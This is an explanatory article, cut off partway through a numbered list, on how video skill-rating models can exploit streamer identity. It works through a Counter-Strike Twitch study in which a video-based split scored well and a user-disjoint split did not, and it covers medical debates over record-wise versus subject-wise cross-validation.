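# Testing whether video models rely on who the streamer is: user-disjoint data splits and shortcut learning

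## How a model can learn the streamer instead of the task

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to reach right answers by a rule its makers did not intend. A model that judges people from video can do this by identifying whose video it is and repeating the label that person had in the training data. A model meant to rate players' skill from live game streams can score well this way without learning anything about skill. Whether a test reveals this shortcut depends on how the researchers divide the videos into training and test sets. In a study of Counter-Strike streams on Twitch, two ways of dividing them gave opposite results.

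### Training data, test data and later use

A model of this kind learns from examples that each pair an input (here a video, or a clip from one) with a label, the answer the model should give, such as "expert" or "novice". A feature is anything in the input that can inform the answer, such as the steadiness of a player's aim or the colour of a banner. Before training, the researchers set some examples aside as the test set. They adjust the model to fit the remaining examples, the training set, and then count its right answers on the test set.

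The test score estimates how well the model will do on future videos, and it is a good estimate only if the test videos resemble the future ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which researchers arrange in practice by splitting the data at random. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed".

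A random split makes the test set resemble the training set, but it does not ensure that either resembles the data the model will later be used on. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore start from the unit that will be new when the model is used. For example, a new brain recording from a patient in the training data is an easier test than a recording from a new patient.

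A video model can be tested on new videos or on new streamers. A video-based split shuffles individual videos, so one streamer's videos can fall in both the training and test sets. A user-disjoint split keeps all of a streamer's videos in the same set. Medical papers call these record-wise and subject-wise splits.

### Shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and leakage

Geirhos and colleagues, who gave the word "shortcut" its standard meaning, illustrated it with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned location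 and ignored shape. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes an i.i.d. test but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. When the test pictures share the training arrangement, the location rule and the intended shape rule score equally well, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

Current usage keeps this idea and ties it to correlation. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call a correlation between a non-essential feature and a label spurious because it tends to change when the data change. They define shortcut learning as relying on such correlations because they are easier to learn than the features that matter. The survey is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Delzer and Bender (2026) complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,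 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that several research communities work on this problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

One workable definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Split the input z into a core part and a spurious part, and let y be the label. During training, the spurious part carries information about y that the core part lacks. During deployment it carries no such information. In symbols:

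- training: y depends on z_spurious, given z_core
- deployment: y is independent of z_spurious, given z_core

For a skill model, the core feature is the play, and a spurious feature might be the streamer's logo. Under a video-based split, the logo predicts the label in the test set just as it did in training, so the test doesn't measure how the model performs when that link is absent, as it may be in deployment. Delzer and Bender note more generally that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set, so the score overstates how well the model generalises.

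If a streamer's videos all show a red fox logo and all have the label "expert", the link between logo and label is a spurious correlation. It exists in the data whether or not anyone trains a model on them, and it becomes a shortcut once a model bases its answers on the logo. In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two things that do not cause each other. Here the confounder is the streamer, who both chose the logo and plays well. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the misleading feature itself, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against.

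That survey also distinguishes correlations that hold in the world from those that arise through sampling, such as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds. A streamer's logo is much like that signature. Fox logos aren't correlated with skill among streamers in general, but they are in a data set where forty videos come from the only streamer with a fox logo.

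Data leakage is a fault in the experiment. Baygin and colleagues define it as information reaching the model during development that would not be available for the prediction it is meant to make. When records of one person are on both sides of the split, they call it group leakage and describe it as "inadvertent recognition of the unit being assessed". *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) uses the term subject leakage when the same individuals appear in both sets. Leakage makes a shortcut possible but does not always produce one, because a model that judges the play itself gains little from having seen the streamer in training.

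Many published papers have this kind of leakage or a similar one. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, cites Kapoor and Narayanan's tally of papers with leakage of any type, which rose from 294 papers in 17 scientific fields in 2023 to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. Roth adds that random splitting hides a mismatch between the split and the intended use, because shuffling destroys the structure that would reveal it.

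### Many videos, one label

Recognising a streamer helps a model predict the label when each streamer has many videos and all of them have the same label. This is normal when the label describes the person, such as a player's rank, which is applied to all of that player's videos. If every streamer appeared in the data only once, recognising them would not help.

Suppose a data set has five videos from each of four streamers, and a video-based split puts four of each streamer's videos in the training set and one in the test set.

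| Streamer | What stays the same in every video | Label | Training videos | Test videos | Answer by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red fox logo | expert | 4 | 1 | expert, right |
| B | webcam in a blue room | novice | 4 | 1 | novice, right |
| C | green frame around the game | expert | 4 | 1 | expert, right |
| D | blurred, low-quality picture | novice | 4 | 1 | novice, right |

A rule with four entries ("red fox: expert", "blue room: novice" and so on) gets all four right without using any information about aim, timing or tactics. No entry applies to a video by a fifth streamer, so its answer there is a guess, which will be right half the time if experts and novices are equally common. Swapping the labels, so that A and C count as novices and B and D as experts, and retraining produces a rule that again gets all four right, even though the labels no longer match skill. A user-level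 permutation test relies on this by shuffling labels among users before retraining.

Identity confounding is the inflation of a test score that occurs when a model recognizes the streamer and recalls their label. It can be partial, since a streamer's label may change. If a streamer moved up a rank during the recording period and nine in ten of their videos have the later label, a model that recalls that label will still be right about nine times in ten for that streamer.

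The toy table also shows why a large number of videos can be misleading, since its twenty rows contain only four pairings of a person with a label. Baygin and colleagues give a rough formula for the effective number of independent records, N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of records, m the average number per person and ρ the correlation between records of the same person. In their example, 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people, with ρ at 0.6, amount to about 48 independent records. As ρ approaches 1, N_eff falls towards 30, the number of people.

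Models trained on real data have also learned to identify where an example came from and use that to predict its label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Identifying the hospital only improved the model's guess, because hospitals have both sick and healthy patients, but identifying a streamer is enough to predict the label when all of that streamer's videos share one.

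Standard training rewards only a low average error, so a model can use any feature that lowers it, including who the streamer is, even though the play is also on screen. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models tend to pick up whatever is easier to learn, and that they favour the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. Both conditions seem likely to hold in a stream, because a logo looks the same in every frame, while skill shows in scattered moments and even an expert has bad rounds.

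### What gives a streamer away

An identity cue is anything in a video that reveals whose it is. A typical game stream is full of them:

- **Logo and name.** Many streamers keep a channel logo on screen, and the game itself may print the player's name whenever that player scores a kill.
- **Face.** A webcam picture usually sits in one corner.
- **Room.** Behind the face are the same shelves, posters and lamps, week after week.
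- **Voice.** If the model receives sound, it also receives the streamer's voice, microphone and alert noises.
- **Overlay layout.** The frames, chat box and donation counters around the game picture keep their places from one stream to the next.
- **Graphics settings.** Players choose their own resolution, brightness and crosshair, and rarely change them.
- **Compression.** Streaming software squeezes the picture at settings that the streamer picks once and then leaves alone, and these affect its sharpness and its pattern of small errors.

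Cropping out the webcam and the logo removes the cues to the streamer's identity that a person would notice first, but other cues remain, and some are hard to see.

A model can tell streamers apart without seeing any images. For *Judging a video by its bitstream cover*, Han, Ding and colleagues (2023) collected 29,142 YouTube clips in 11 categories, more than 6,000 hours of video, and kept only the compressed size of each frame in bits. Video compression stores most frames as changes from other frames, so a still scene takes few bits and a cut or a fast camera movement takes many. The series of frame sizes therefore traces the rhythm of the editing. From these series, a standard neural network told individual vloggers (people who publish personal video shows) apart with over 90% accuracy, both among cooking and health vloggers and among beauty and fashion vloggers. The researchers attribute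 this to editing style. They had re-encoded all clips with the same software and settings, so differences in the uploaders' own settings probably explain little of the result.

The exception was gaming, where the network struggled because most videos combine recorded play with a commentator's head in the corner and so have much the same rhythm. *Leveraging Compressed Frame Sizes for Ultra-Fast Video Classification* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 80% accuracy for 39 vloggers and again identifies gaming as difficult. Both papers use the same number of clips, so the later one is hardly independent confirmation. The team also doesn't report whether clips from the same video could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, some of the accuracy may come from recognising the video rather than its maker.

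For game streams, then, frame sizes alone are weak evidence. But a skill model normally receives the full picture, including the logo, face and overlay, which holds far more information than one number per frame. The 2023 experiments also hint that encoder settings leave a strong trace in a video. In the test on broad categories, a network trained on clips at 1.5 megabits per second reached 85.6% accuracy on clips at that rate and 42.5% on clips at a third of that rate. Han and colleagues treat this as a limit on their method. In a data set where each streamer always uses the same encoder settings, the same sensitivity could help a model tell streamers apart.

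### Scores and baselines

In a hypothetical test set of ten videos, six are by experts and four are by novices. A model labels seven videos "expert", five of them correctly, and three "novice", two of them correctly. Its accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 0.70.

Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, which is 5/7 (0.71) for experts and 2/3 (0.67) for novices. Recall is the share of a class that the model finds, which is 5/6 (0.83) for experts and 2/4 (0.50) for novices. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.77 for experts and 0.57 for novices. Weighted F1 averages the two F1 scores in proportion to class size, which gives 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.69.

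Many models give each video a score and then apply a cut-off to classify it. AUC measures how well the scores rank the videos before the cut-off is applied. It is the chance that a random positive example has a higher score than a random negative one. For example, six expert videos and four novice videos make 24 expert-novice pairs. If the expert video has the higher score in 20 of them, the AUC is 20/24, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

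The majority-class baseline is the score of a rule that always gives the most common label, here "expert".

| | Model | Always "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The baseline depends on the measure. In this example, a score of 0.55 beats the baseline for weighted F1 but not for accuracy. The baseline also depends on the mix of classes, which can shift when whole streamers move between the training and test sets. Precision is sensitive to this mix too. Baygin and colleagues describe a classifier that ranks cases equally well in two groups, with an AUC of 0.934. Its precision is 94.4% in the group where half the cases are positive, but only 47.2% in the group where one in twenty is.

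A better metric does not fix a leaky split. Baygin and colleagues point this out for balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for the two classes, which corrects for unequal class sizes but not for leakage between subjects. The four-entry rule from the toy table scores 1.0 on accuracy, weighted F1 and AUC.

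## The Counter-Strike study in which two splits gave opposite results

A real counterpart to the toy table comes from Twitch, where people broadcast themselves playing games live while viewers write in a chat window beside the video. Two teams of researchers have tried to rate players of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a five-against-five first-person shooter, from such broadcasts. Both teams used the same recordings, and the later team split them in two ways, by video and by player.

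### Recording the ranked streamers

Belova, He and Zhong (2019), in *E-Sports Talent Scouting Based on Multimodal Twitch Stream Data*, wanted to find talented players automatically. Their labels came from the ESEA League, an online community that ranks about 2,000 Counter-Strike players in four sections, from A (the highest) to D. The researchers found Twitch channels for 748 players through their ESEA profiles. From January to April 2019, their software monitored these channels and recorded five minutes when a player came online, at most once a day for each player. This produced 3,330 clips from 368 of the players.

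The models had to predict whether a player had been in section A at any time in those four months. Each player therefore had only one label, but the team split the data by player, so recognising someone from the training set could not help a model on the validation set. For the video models, the training set had 270 players (2,521 clips) and the validation set, on which the team measured its results, had 98 players (809 clips). In both sets, 40% of the players had been in section A.

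One video network received still frames, and another received optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. The team trained each network in four ways, using each of two objectives with and without a warm-up task of predicting a channel's follower count. They then averaged the scores of each player's clips.

| Input | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Still frames | 0.489 | 0.609 |
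| Motion | 0.557 | 0.708 |
| Sound | 0.339 | 0.585 |
| Text of the chat | 0.482 | 0.551 |
| Number of chat messages per day | 0.553 | 0.784 |

The 0.708 is the best of eight video results on the same 98 players, and the team had no further test set to confirm it on, so it is probably somewhat too high. A model that pooled all the inputs reached 0.797, but it had used the validation players' ranks, and Belova and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the others.

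The message counts were the strongest single input, although they don't measure how anyone plays. The researchers attributed this to popular players tending to be good ones. After inspecting the visual features used by the video models, they suspected that these worked because of "specific visual elements that appear and persist on the screen" while a player is in a "time-out" phase. Even a network tested only on new players may therefore have judged them by something other than their play. The researchers also noticed that some channels listed under Counter-Strike were showing advertisements, unrelated activity or a player waiting for teammates.

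### Half the clips showed something else

Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Assessing Gaming Skills in Online Streaming*, reused this data set and labelled by hand what each clip showed. Of the 3,303 clips, 1,620 showed Counter-Strike, 617 showed other first-person shooters, 428 showed other kinds of games and 638 showed no game. So about half the clips behind the 2019 results did not show the game whose players the models were rating. Zhang and Wang kept the 1,620 Counter-Strike clips, which came from 268 players, an average of about six per player.

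Zhang and Wang give 748 users before cleaning, but in the 2019 paper 748 is the number of players tracked, and only 368 of them appear in a recording. If 368 is the right starting point, the cleaning removed 100 players, not 480. The clip totals also differ slightly, with 3,303 in Zhang and Wang and 3,330 in the 2019 paper. Zhang and Wang's four categories do add up to 3,303, so a few files may have gone missing between the two projects. These differences don't affect the comparison of splits, which uses only the cleaned data, but they do affect how much of the original sample the cleaned data represent.

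In the cleaned data, 56% of clips are by section A players, 19% by B, 13% by C and 12% by D. Belova and colleagues report that 40% of players are in section A, so A's share of clips is well above its share of players. A players may have streamed more often. They may also have been more likely to have Counter-Strike on screen when the recorder captured their streams. In that case, a network could have done better on the uncleaned data just by detecting which game was on. Neither paper gives the figures needed to test these explanations.

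### A network for reading lips

Zhang and Wang predicted the exact section, A to D, rather than only whether it was A. They first reduced each clip to 320 by 240 pixels and one frame per second so that all five minutes would fit in memory. They also computed 20 numbers per time step to describe the spectrum of the sound.

The network has one branch for the picture and one for the sound. In the picture branch, a three-dimensional convolution slides small filters across the frames and through time, so each filter can respond to a pattern spanning several frames. A residual network, a standard deep network for images, condenses the result into a list of numbers for each time step. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network for sequences, then processes these lists both forwards and backwards in time, so the network can use earlier and later parts of the clip to interpret each step. The sound branch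 has a residual network and a GRU but no three-dimensional convolution. Another GRU combines the two branches, and a final layer turns its output into four probabilities, one per section. Each clip reaches the GRUs as a sequence of 30 steps, each covering about ten seconds.

Zhang and Wang trained the branches separately and then together. They credit the design to LipNet, a lipreading system from 2016, but LipNet has no sound branch and no residual network. Their description fits the system in *End-to-end Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Petridis, Stafylakis and colleagues, 2018) much better. That system used two branches with residual networks and GRUs, a further GRU to join them and the same order of training, starting at the same learning rate of 0.0003. Zhang and Wang do not cite that paper, so the link is a guess based on the resemblance.

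### The same network, split two ways

For the video-based split, Zhang and Wang randomly assigned 80% of clips to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. To find out how much their models relied on who the player was, they also made a user-disjoint split, with 80% of the players in the training set and the rest divided between the other two sets. The table gives the weighted F1 of the main variants. A dash means they report no result for that combination.

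| Model | Video-based split | User-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.510 | – |
| Picture only | 0.821 | – |
| Picture and sound | 0.825 | 0.487 |
| Picture and sound, with matching penalty | 0.850 | 0.477 |
| Picture and sound, with ranking warm-up | – | 0.535 |
| Picture and sound, centre of the frame only | 0.531 | – |

Always answering "A" scores 0.500 in Zhang and Wang's table, which fits the user-disjoint test set. The network reached 0.825 when it had trained on other clips by the same players, but did slightly worse than this constant answer when the players were new. Zhang and Wang call the discrepancy interesting and confusing, and suspect that the network was recognizing the players.

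The way the 2019 team recorded the streams supports them. The software took at most one clip per player per day, so two clips of the same player almost never come from the same broadcast. Anything the network carried over from training clips to test clips therefore had to last from one day to the next, like a logo, a webcam corner or an overlay, rather than the map or opponents in one match. There were also many opportunities for such carryover. If a player has six clips and one is in the test set, the chance that none of the other five is in the training set is about 1 in 3,000.

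A leaky test can change which model a team chooses, as the matching penalty shows. Zhang and Wang added this term to the training objective to push the sound branch's output towards that of the picture branch, which had done better alone. The penalty raised the F1 from 0.825 to 0.850 on the video-based split, which they present as an improvement, but lowered it from 0.487 to 0.477 on the user-disjoint split. Both differences are small enough to be noise, but a team with only the video-based result would have adopted the penalty and reported progress.

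A weak result on new players could also mean that training failed. Zhang and Wang found training on the user-disjoint split unstable, and the network sometimes collapsed into answering "A" every time. They tried showing the rarer sections more often, weighting them more heavily, and adding a warm-up in which each branch learned from pairs of clips, some from the same section and some from different ones. The warm-up steadied the training and raised the F1 to 0.535, above the score for always answering "A". Its weighted recall (equivalent to accuracy) was 0.593, still below the 0.640 for always answering "A". With only about 27 players in the test set, differences this small are weak evidence either way. The network therefore still failed to rate new players after at least one fix for the unstable training, although nobody has shown that a better-trained network would fail too.

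### What the mask removed

Zhang and Wang first compared the network's branches to find where the signal came from. The picture alone scored almost as much as picture and sound together, and sound alone scored far less, so they concluded that the players' voices were not the main source. That is reasonable for this network, but a better sound model might well recognise the voices.

They then reran the video-based test using only the centre of each frame, "about 80% of the whole frame". The F1 fell from 0.825 to 0.531, and they inferred that the network had relied mostly on the edges of the picture.

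The inference about the edges is sound, but it does not settle whether the edges revealed the streamer's identity or skill. Streamers put logos, webcam pictures and decorative frames near the edges, where the game also shows the minimap with the positions of the player and teammates (top left), health (bottom left), weapons (bottom right) and the score (top). A good player presumably keeps more health and carries better weapons, so masking the edges removes possible evidence of skill along with the signs of identity. The model's score should therefore fall whether it relied on identity or skill.

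It's surprising that masking so little of the frame lowered the score so much. If the researchers kept 80% of the frame's area and the same proportions, the mask covered about 17 pixels on each side and 13 at the top and bottom. If they kept 80% of the width and 80% of the height, it covered 32 and 24. Either mask would hide a small logo or a line of text, but only the edge of a typical webcam picture or the minimap. Zhang and Wang also don't state whether they retrained the network on masked clips. If they masked only the test clips, part of the fall could come from showing the network pictures unlike any it had trained on. The network still scored above chance on the masked clips, since always answering "A" would score only about 0.40 on this split.

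The user-disjoint result helps interpret the masking experiment. The network received the whole frame, including the health bar, minimap and weapons, and still could not rate new players. If it could have learned signs of skill from those displays that applied to other people, it should have scored better than a constant answer. So whatever information the edges of the frame provided on the video-based split seems to have helped only with players the network had already seen. This suggests that the network relied on identity, though the two experiments differ in more than one way. A masked run on the user-disjoint split would have been useful, as would a direct test of whether the network could identify the players.

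### One region of the screen at a time

Zhang and Wang next fed the network single regions of the screen, using only the picture branch, and then all five regions together.

| Region | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top banner (score and teams) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Weapons | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Health bar | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Centre, where the player aims | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
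| Minimap | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| All five | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The paper does not name the split behind these rows, but it was probably the user-disjoint one. The results table marks every video-based row as such and leaves these unmarked, and the text compares them with the 0.487 that the full network scored on new players.

On that reading, no part of the game's own display let the network rate new players better than it would by giving them all the same rating. This makes it less likely that the mask lowered F1 by hiding evidence of skill. If the rows instead come from the video-based split, the health bar, minimap and weapons reveal little about skill or identity, and the missing 0.3 of F1 must have come from something else near the edge, such as the streamers' own graphics. In both cases, the game's displays are a poor explanation for the 0.825.

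A small region may still be informative even if the network fails when given only that region. Zhang and Wang suggest that the network may need several regions at once to use any of them, since a position on the minimap is more informative alongside the player's view. Their network combines the regions only at a late stage. They also suspect that the minimap adds noise, which would explain why all five regions together did worse than the top banner or the weapons alone.

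Sampling the video at one frame per second also makes it harder for any model to predict skill. A gunfight can start and end between two frames, so the sampling removed much of the play but kept most of what identifies the player.

### A probable leak through the chat

Adding chat gave the best scores on new players. The messages date from different days than the clips, so Zhang and Wang could not match them up. Instead, they pooled all the messages on a channel and trained a separate language model to predict the streamer's section from them. They then fed its output into the main network as a kind of prior estimate. F1 on the user-disjoint split rose from 0.487 without chat to 0.587 or 0.597, depending on where they inserted the output. Accuracy rose to 0.649 and 0.684, the only accuracies on that split above the 0.640 from always giving the same answer.

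The chat data probably leaked information about streamers between the training and test sets. The researchers tried splitting it both by user and by message, and chose the split by message because some channels had more than 10,000 messages and others fewer than ten. That split can put messages from one channel in both sets. Although the clips were user-disjoint, the system as a whole may not have been, because the chat model may have been trained on messages from the channel of a player who was new to the main network. It could then have learned that player's section from those messages. Regular viewers, running jokes and the streamer's name would be enough to recognise the channel.

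This is an inference from the description of the training. Zhang and Wang don't report whether they kept the test players' messages out of the chat model by some other means. The 2019 results support the inference somewhat, since Belova and colleagues also split the chat data by player and found that the text had almost no predictive value, with AUCs between 0.482 and 0.551. But the chat result could also have an explanation that doesn't depend on the model having seen the test players' messages. A model that receives all of a channel's messages may be able to detect how many there are, and message counts were the best predictor in 2019 even for new players.

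With chat added, the network got no clips from sections C or D right. This is evidence against a complete leak, because a chat model that had simply memorised each channel's section should have helped there too. Zhang and Wang could not explain the failure. They rule out class imbalance because, they say, the messages are quite balanced by section and by user. That contradicts both their reason for splitting by message and their own counts, which show 129,104 messages for section A and 13,126 for B. Retraining the chat model without the test players would show how much of the gain was real.

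### The lipreader on new speakers

Seven years earlier, the same kind of comparison had produced a milder outcome for LipNet, the system Zhang and Wang name as their model. In *LipNet*, Assael, Shillingford and colleagues (2016) trained a network to turn silent video of a mouth into text. They used the GRID corpus, in which 34 people each speak 1,000 six-word sentences of a fixed pattern, such as "place red at C zero again". In one test they held out two men and two women entirely. In the other they held out 255 random sentences from each speaker and trained on the rest, so every test speaker also appeared in training. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

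| System | New speakers | Familiar speakers |
|---|---|---|
| LipNet | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| LipNet without its language model | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| Variant that filters each frame separately | 26.7% | 11.6% |
| Earlier design, retrained | 52.8% | 26.3% |

All four systems made at least twice as many errors on new speakers. But LipNet still got just over one word in ten wrong, while three hearing-impaired lipreaders averaged 47.7% errors on the new speakers.

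The gap has a different cause from the one on Twitch. A GRID speaker says a thousand different sentences, so knowing who is speaking does not reveal the words. Familiarity helps legitimately because the network has already learned how that person's lips move. On Twitch, knowing the player gives the answer. A difference between the two kinds of split therefore does not prove identity confounding. The Counter-Strike case is suspicious because each player has one fixed label and performance fell to the level of a constant answer.

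Later lipreading systems have improved far more on familiar speakers than on new ones. *NAVIR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for robots, lists a 2024 system with an error rate of 1.83% on familiar GRID speakers and 10.21% on new ones. Compared with LipNet, from eight years earlier, its error rate is more than 60% lower on familiar speakers but only about 10% lower on new ones.

### Skill and identity in newer work

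Rating the skill of unseen people from video is hard even with far more data. In *BASKET*, Pan, Zhang and Bertasius (2025) collected highlight videos of 32,232 basketball players and tested models on grading 20 skills on a five-point scale. They kept each player's videos in one set. The best of nine video models graded 28.5% correctly, where guessing gives 20%, after training on roughly 19,500 players. Zhang and Wang had about 214 players. The most experienced human annotators reached 72%, so the videos contain evidence of skill that the models did not use. A low score on new Counter-Strike players is therefore unsurprising, but the 0.825 needs explaining. *SkillSight* (2025), which describes a system for judging skill from first-person video and the wearer's gaze, also puts different people in the training and test sets.

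Newer work suggests that the way people play Counter-Strike can reveal their identity, as logos and faces can. In *Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces*, Xuchen Zhang (2026, not the Zhang of the Twitch study) trained a model to decide whether two match records come from the same player. The records are logs of positions, aim and actions from the game's successor, Counter-Strike 2, and contain no images. On players absent from training, the model reached an AUC of 0.926 for one collection of matches and 0.956 for matches between professionals. Aiming and other low-level habits identified players most reliably. A skill model could therefore recognise a player from the play alone, even in video with no logos or faces.

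That is unlikely to have happened on Twitch. One of the habits in the 2026 model is how much a player slows down in the quarter of a second before a shot, and a network that receives one frame per second cannot measure it. Zhang and Wang's network more likely recognised the players' fixed surroundings.

*Scouting By Reward* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to video. It presents a scouting tool that rates how closely a clip matches the style of each of five star players, using game logs and machine-written descriptions of the footage. For the test, the researchers removed names, on-screen displays, the radar and the sound. The tool picked the right player in 84% of clips, against 57% for four professional analysts. It had trained on all five players, so the test measured recognition, not skill. The researchers could not remove the decorative patterns on weapons and gloves, which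 they said may have given the human raters clues. In an ordinary stream, these patterns would be an identity cue in the middle of the frame, which a mask over the edges would not cover.

None of these Counter-Strike projects rates skill under both kinds of split, so nobody has yet repeated Zhang and Wang's comparison on better data. *EgoCS-400K* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the footage needed to do so. The team rendered more than 400,000 first-person videos from the replay files of over 1,000 professional matches, to train models that simulate game worlds. Because the pictures come from the game and not from anyone's stream, they should contain no webcams or channel graphics, and the team encoded all the videos with the same settings. The videos run at 32 frames per second, and each is stored with the player's identity, which makes it straightforward to split them by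 player. But all the players are professionals, so a repeat of the Twitch study would also need replays from weaker players. These would have to be rendered in the same way, or the source of the footage would itself predict the label.

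## Deciding whether the test should use unseen streamers

A user-disjoint split suits some uses of a skill model but not others, so researchers first have to decide what the test score should predict. Belova and colleagues, who wanted to scout for talent, also recorded 9,928 Counter-Strike streamers without a league profile, the kind of players a scout would search. These streamers have no past labels for a scouting tool to reuse, so the tool should be tested on players the model has not seen.

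A streaming platform might instead want to follow players it already knows and notice when one of them improves. A model for this purpose can legitimately use a player's past videos and ranks. It is only worth building if ranks can change, because otherwise looking up a player's rank would be easier than predicting it and always correct.

The ESEA League updates players' sections every month, and Belova and colleagues collected each player's section for all four months. But they had trouble aligning the monthly ranks with the recordings, so each player has only one label. Their data therefore can't be used to test whether a model detects improvement within those four months.

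They did later make one such check, looking up the May ranks of 63 players who had been below section A but whom their pooled model had rated highly. The higher the model had rated these players, the more likely they were to have moved up (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, was 0.30, with p = 0.004). Recalled labels can't explain this, since all 63 players had the same label, "not A". Popularity might explain it, because the pooled model also used the number of chat messages.

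### When a random split gives the right answer

Researchers often use cross-validation, which repeats the split until every record has been in the test set once and averages the results. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, show that cross-validation with random splits estimates the error correctly on average if a test record relates to the training data in the same way as a future record will. In symbols, (x_new, y_new, T) must have the same joint distribution as (x_test, y_test, T), where x is the input, y the label and T the training set. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, gave a similar criterion for squared error, which the 2025 paper extends to any measure of error.

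Correlation between records therefore doesn't spoil a random split by itself. What matters is whether the same correlation will exist when the model is in use. Yuval and Rosset illustrate this with a model in which the outcome depends on the input, on an effect u of the person or object measured, and on an effect s of the day. Applied to streams, it gives three cases:

- **Random split:** a test clip shares u with other clips by the same streamer, and may share s with clips from the same day.
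- **Known streamer, new day:** the clip shares u with the training data, but s is new.
- **New streamer, new day:** both u and s are new.

Using identity is legitimate when the streamer is known, because the best prediction then includes an estimate of u. If the streamer is new, there is nothing to estimate u from, so the prediction must use the input alone.

Some tasks on the Twitch data meet the condition for a random split. When Zhang and Wang sorted the clips by content, they could have labelled 1,000 random clips by hand and trained a model to label the rest. The remaining clips would have come from the same streamers and months, so a random split of the 1,000 would have been the right test. If one streamer always played the same game, recognising that streamer would have helped the model label the remaining clips correctly.

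Yuval and Rosset also derive a correction that researchers can add to the random-split score when the condition fails. The correction requires a statistical model of how the records are correlated, which is hard to specify for raw video, so holding out whole streamers is simpler.

### The case for holding people out

The main debate over this choice took place in medicine, where researchers trained models to diagnose people from phone and wearable sensors. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the split must match how the model will be used. A model meant to diagnose new patients should therefore be tested with a subject-wise (user-disjoint) split, not a record-wise one.

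Their example has four people, two healthy and two with Parkinson's disease, and a model whose only input is walking speed. The healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the patients at 0.6 and 0.2. When the model is tested on people who are not in its training data, it misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so its accuracy is about 50%. If there are ten recordings of each person and the split is record-wise, the training data for one recording of the slow healthy person can include the other nine, all at exactly 0.4 metres per second and labelled "healthy". The model then scores 100% because nobody else walks at that speed.

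Saeb and colleagues then compared the two splits on real data from 30 people who carried a phone during six activities, including walking, sitting and climbing stairs. With a subject-wise split, the error was 27% with data from two people and fell to 9% with 30. With a record-wise split, it was about 2% however many people they used. The gap shows that a record-wise score is a poor guide to performance on new people. As with LipNet, the model benefited from having learned how particular people move. This isn't identity confounding in the strict sense, because everyone did all six activities, so recognising the person did not reveal the activity.

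Their simulation is closer to the streamer problem, since each simulated person has one fixed label. The value of each feature in each record was

value = aβ + bu + cv + dε

β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The term u differs between people but is the same in all of a person's records, like a streamer's logo. v changes from record to record, and ε is a little extra noise. The team simulated between 4 and 32 people with 100 records each, trained models under both splits, and measured the true error on ten newly generated people.

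The subject-wise error was close to the true error, while the record-wise error was far too low. With few people, making u larger sharply raised the subject-wise error but left the record-wise error almost unchanged, because the model already had records from nearly everyone in the test set. The gap narrowed but didn't close as the team added people, who became harder to tell apart.

The same gap appears in real recordings with one label per person. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports an audit of models that detect Parkinson's disease from the voice. On the same data, the AUC was 0.892 with record-wise splits and 0.693 with subject-wise splits. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.087 to 0.330, so record-wise splits clearly gave a higher AUC, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

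### Little's objection

Max Little, who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, disagreed with its remedy. The journal printed his criticism beside comments from a second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb's team, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little accepts that models can learn to recognise people. His argument is that splitting by person creates a new problem:

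1. The standard theory of cross-validation requires all records to be independent draws from the same distribution.
2. Records can cluster by person and still meet this requirement. Imagine drawing each record by picking a person at random and then picking a value from that person's own range. One person's records will resemble each other, but every record is an independent draw from the same mixture of people.
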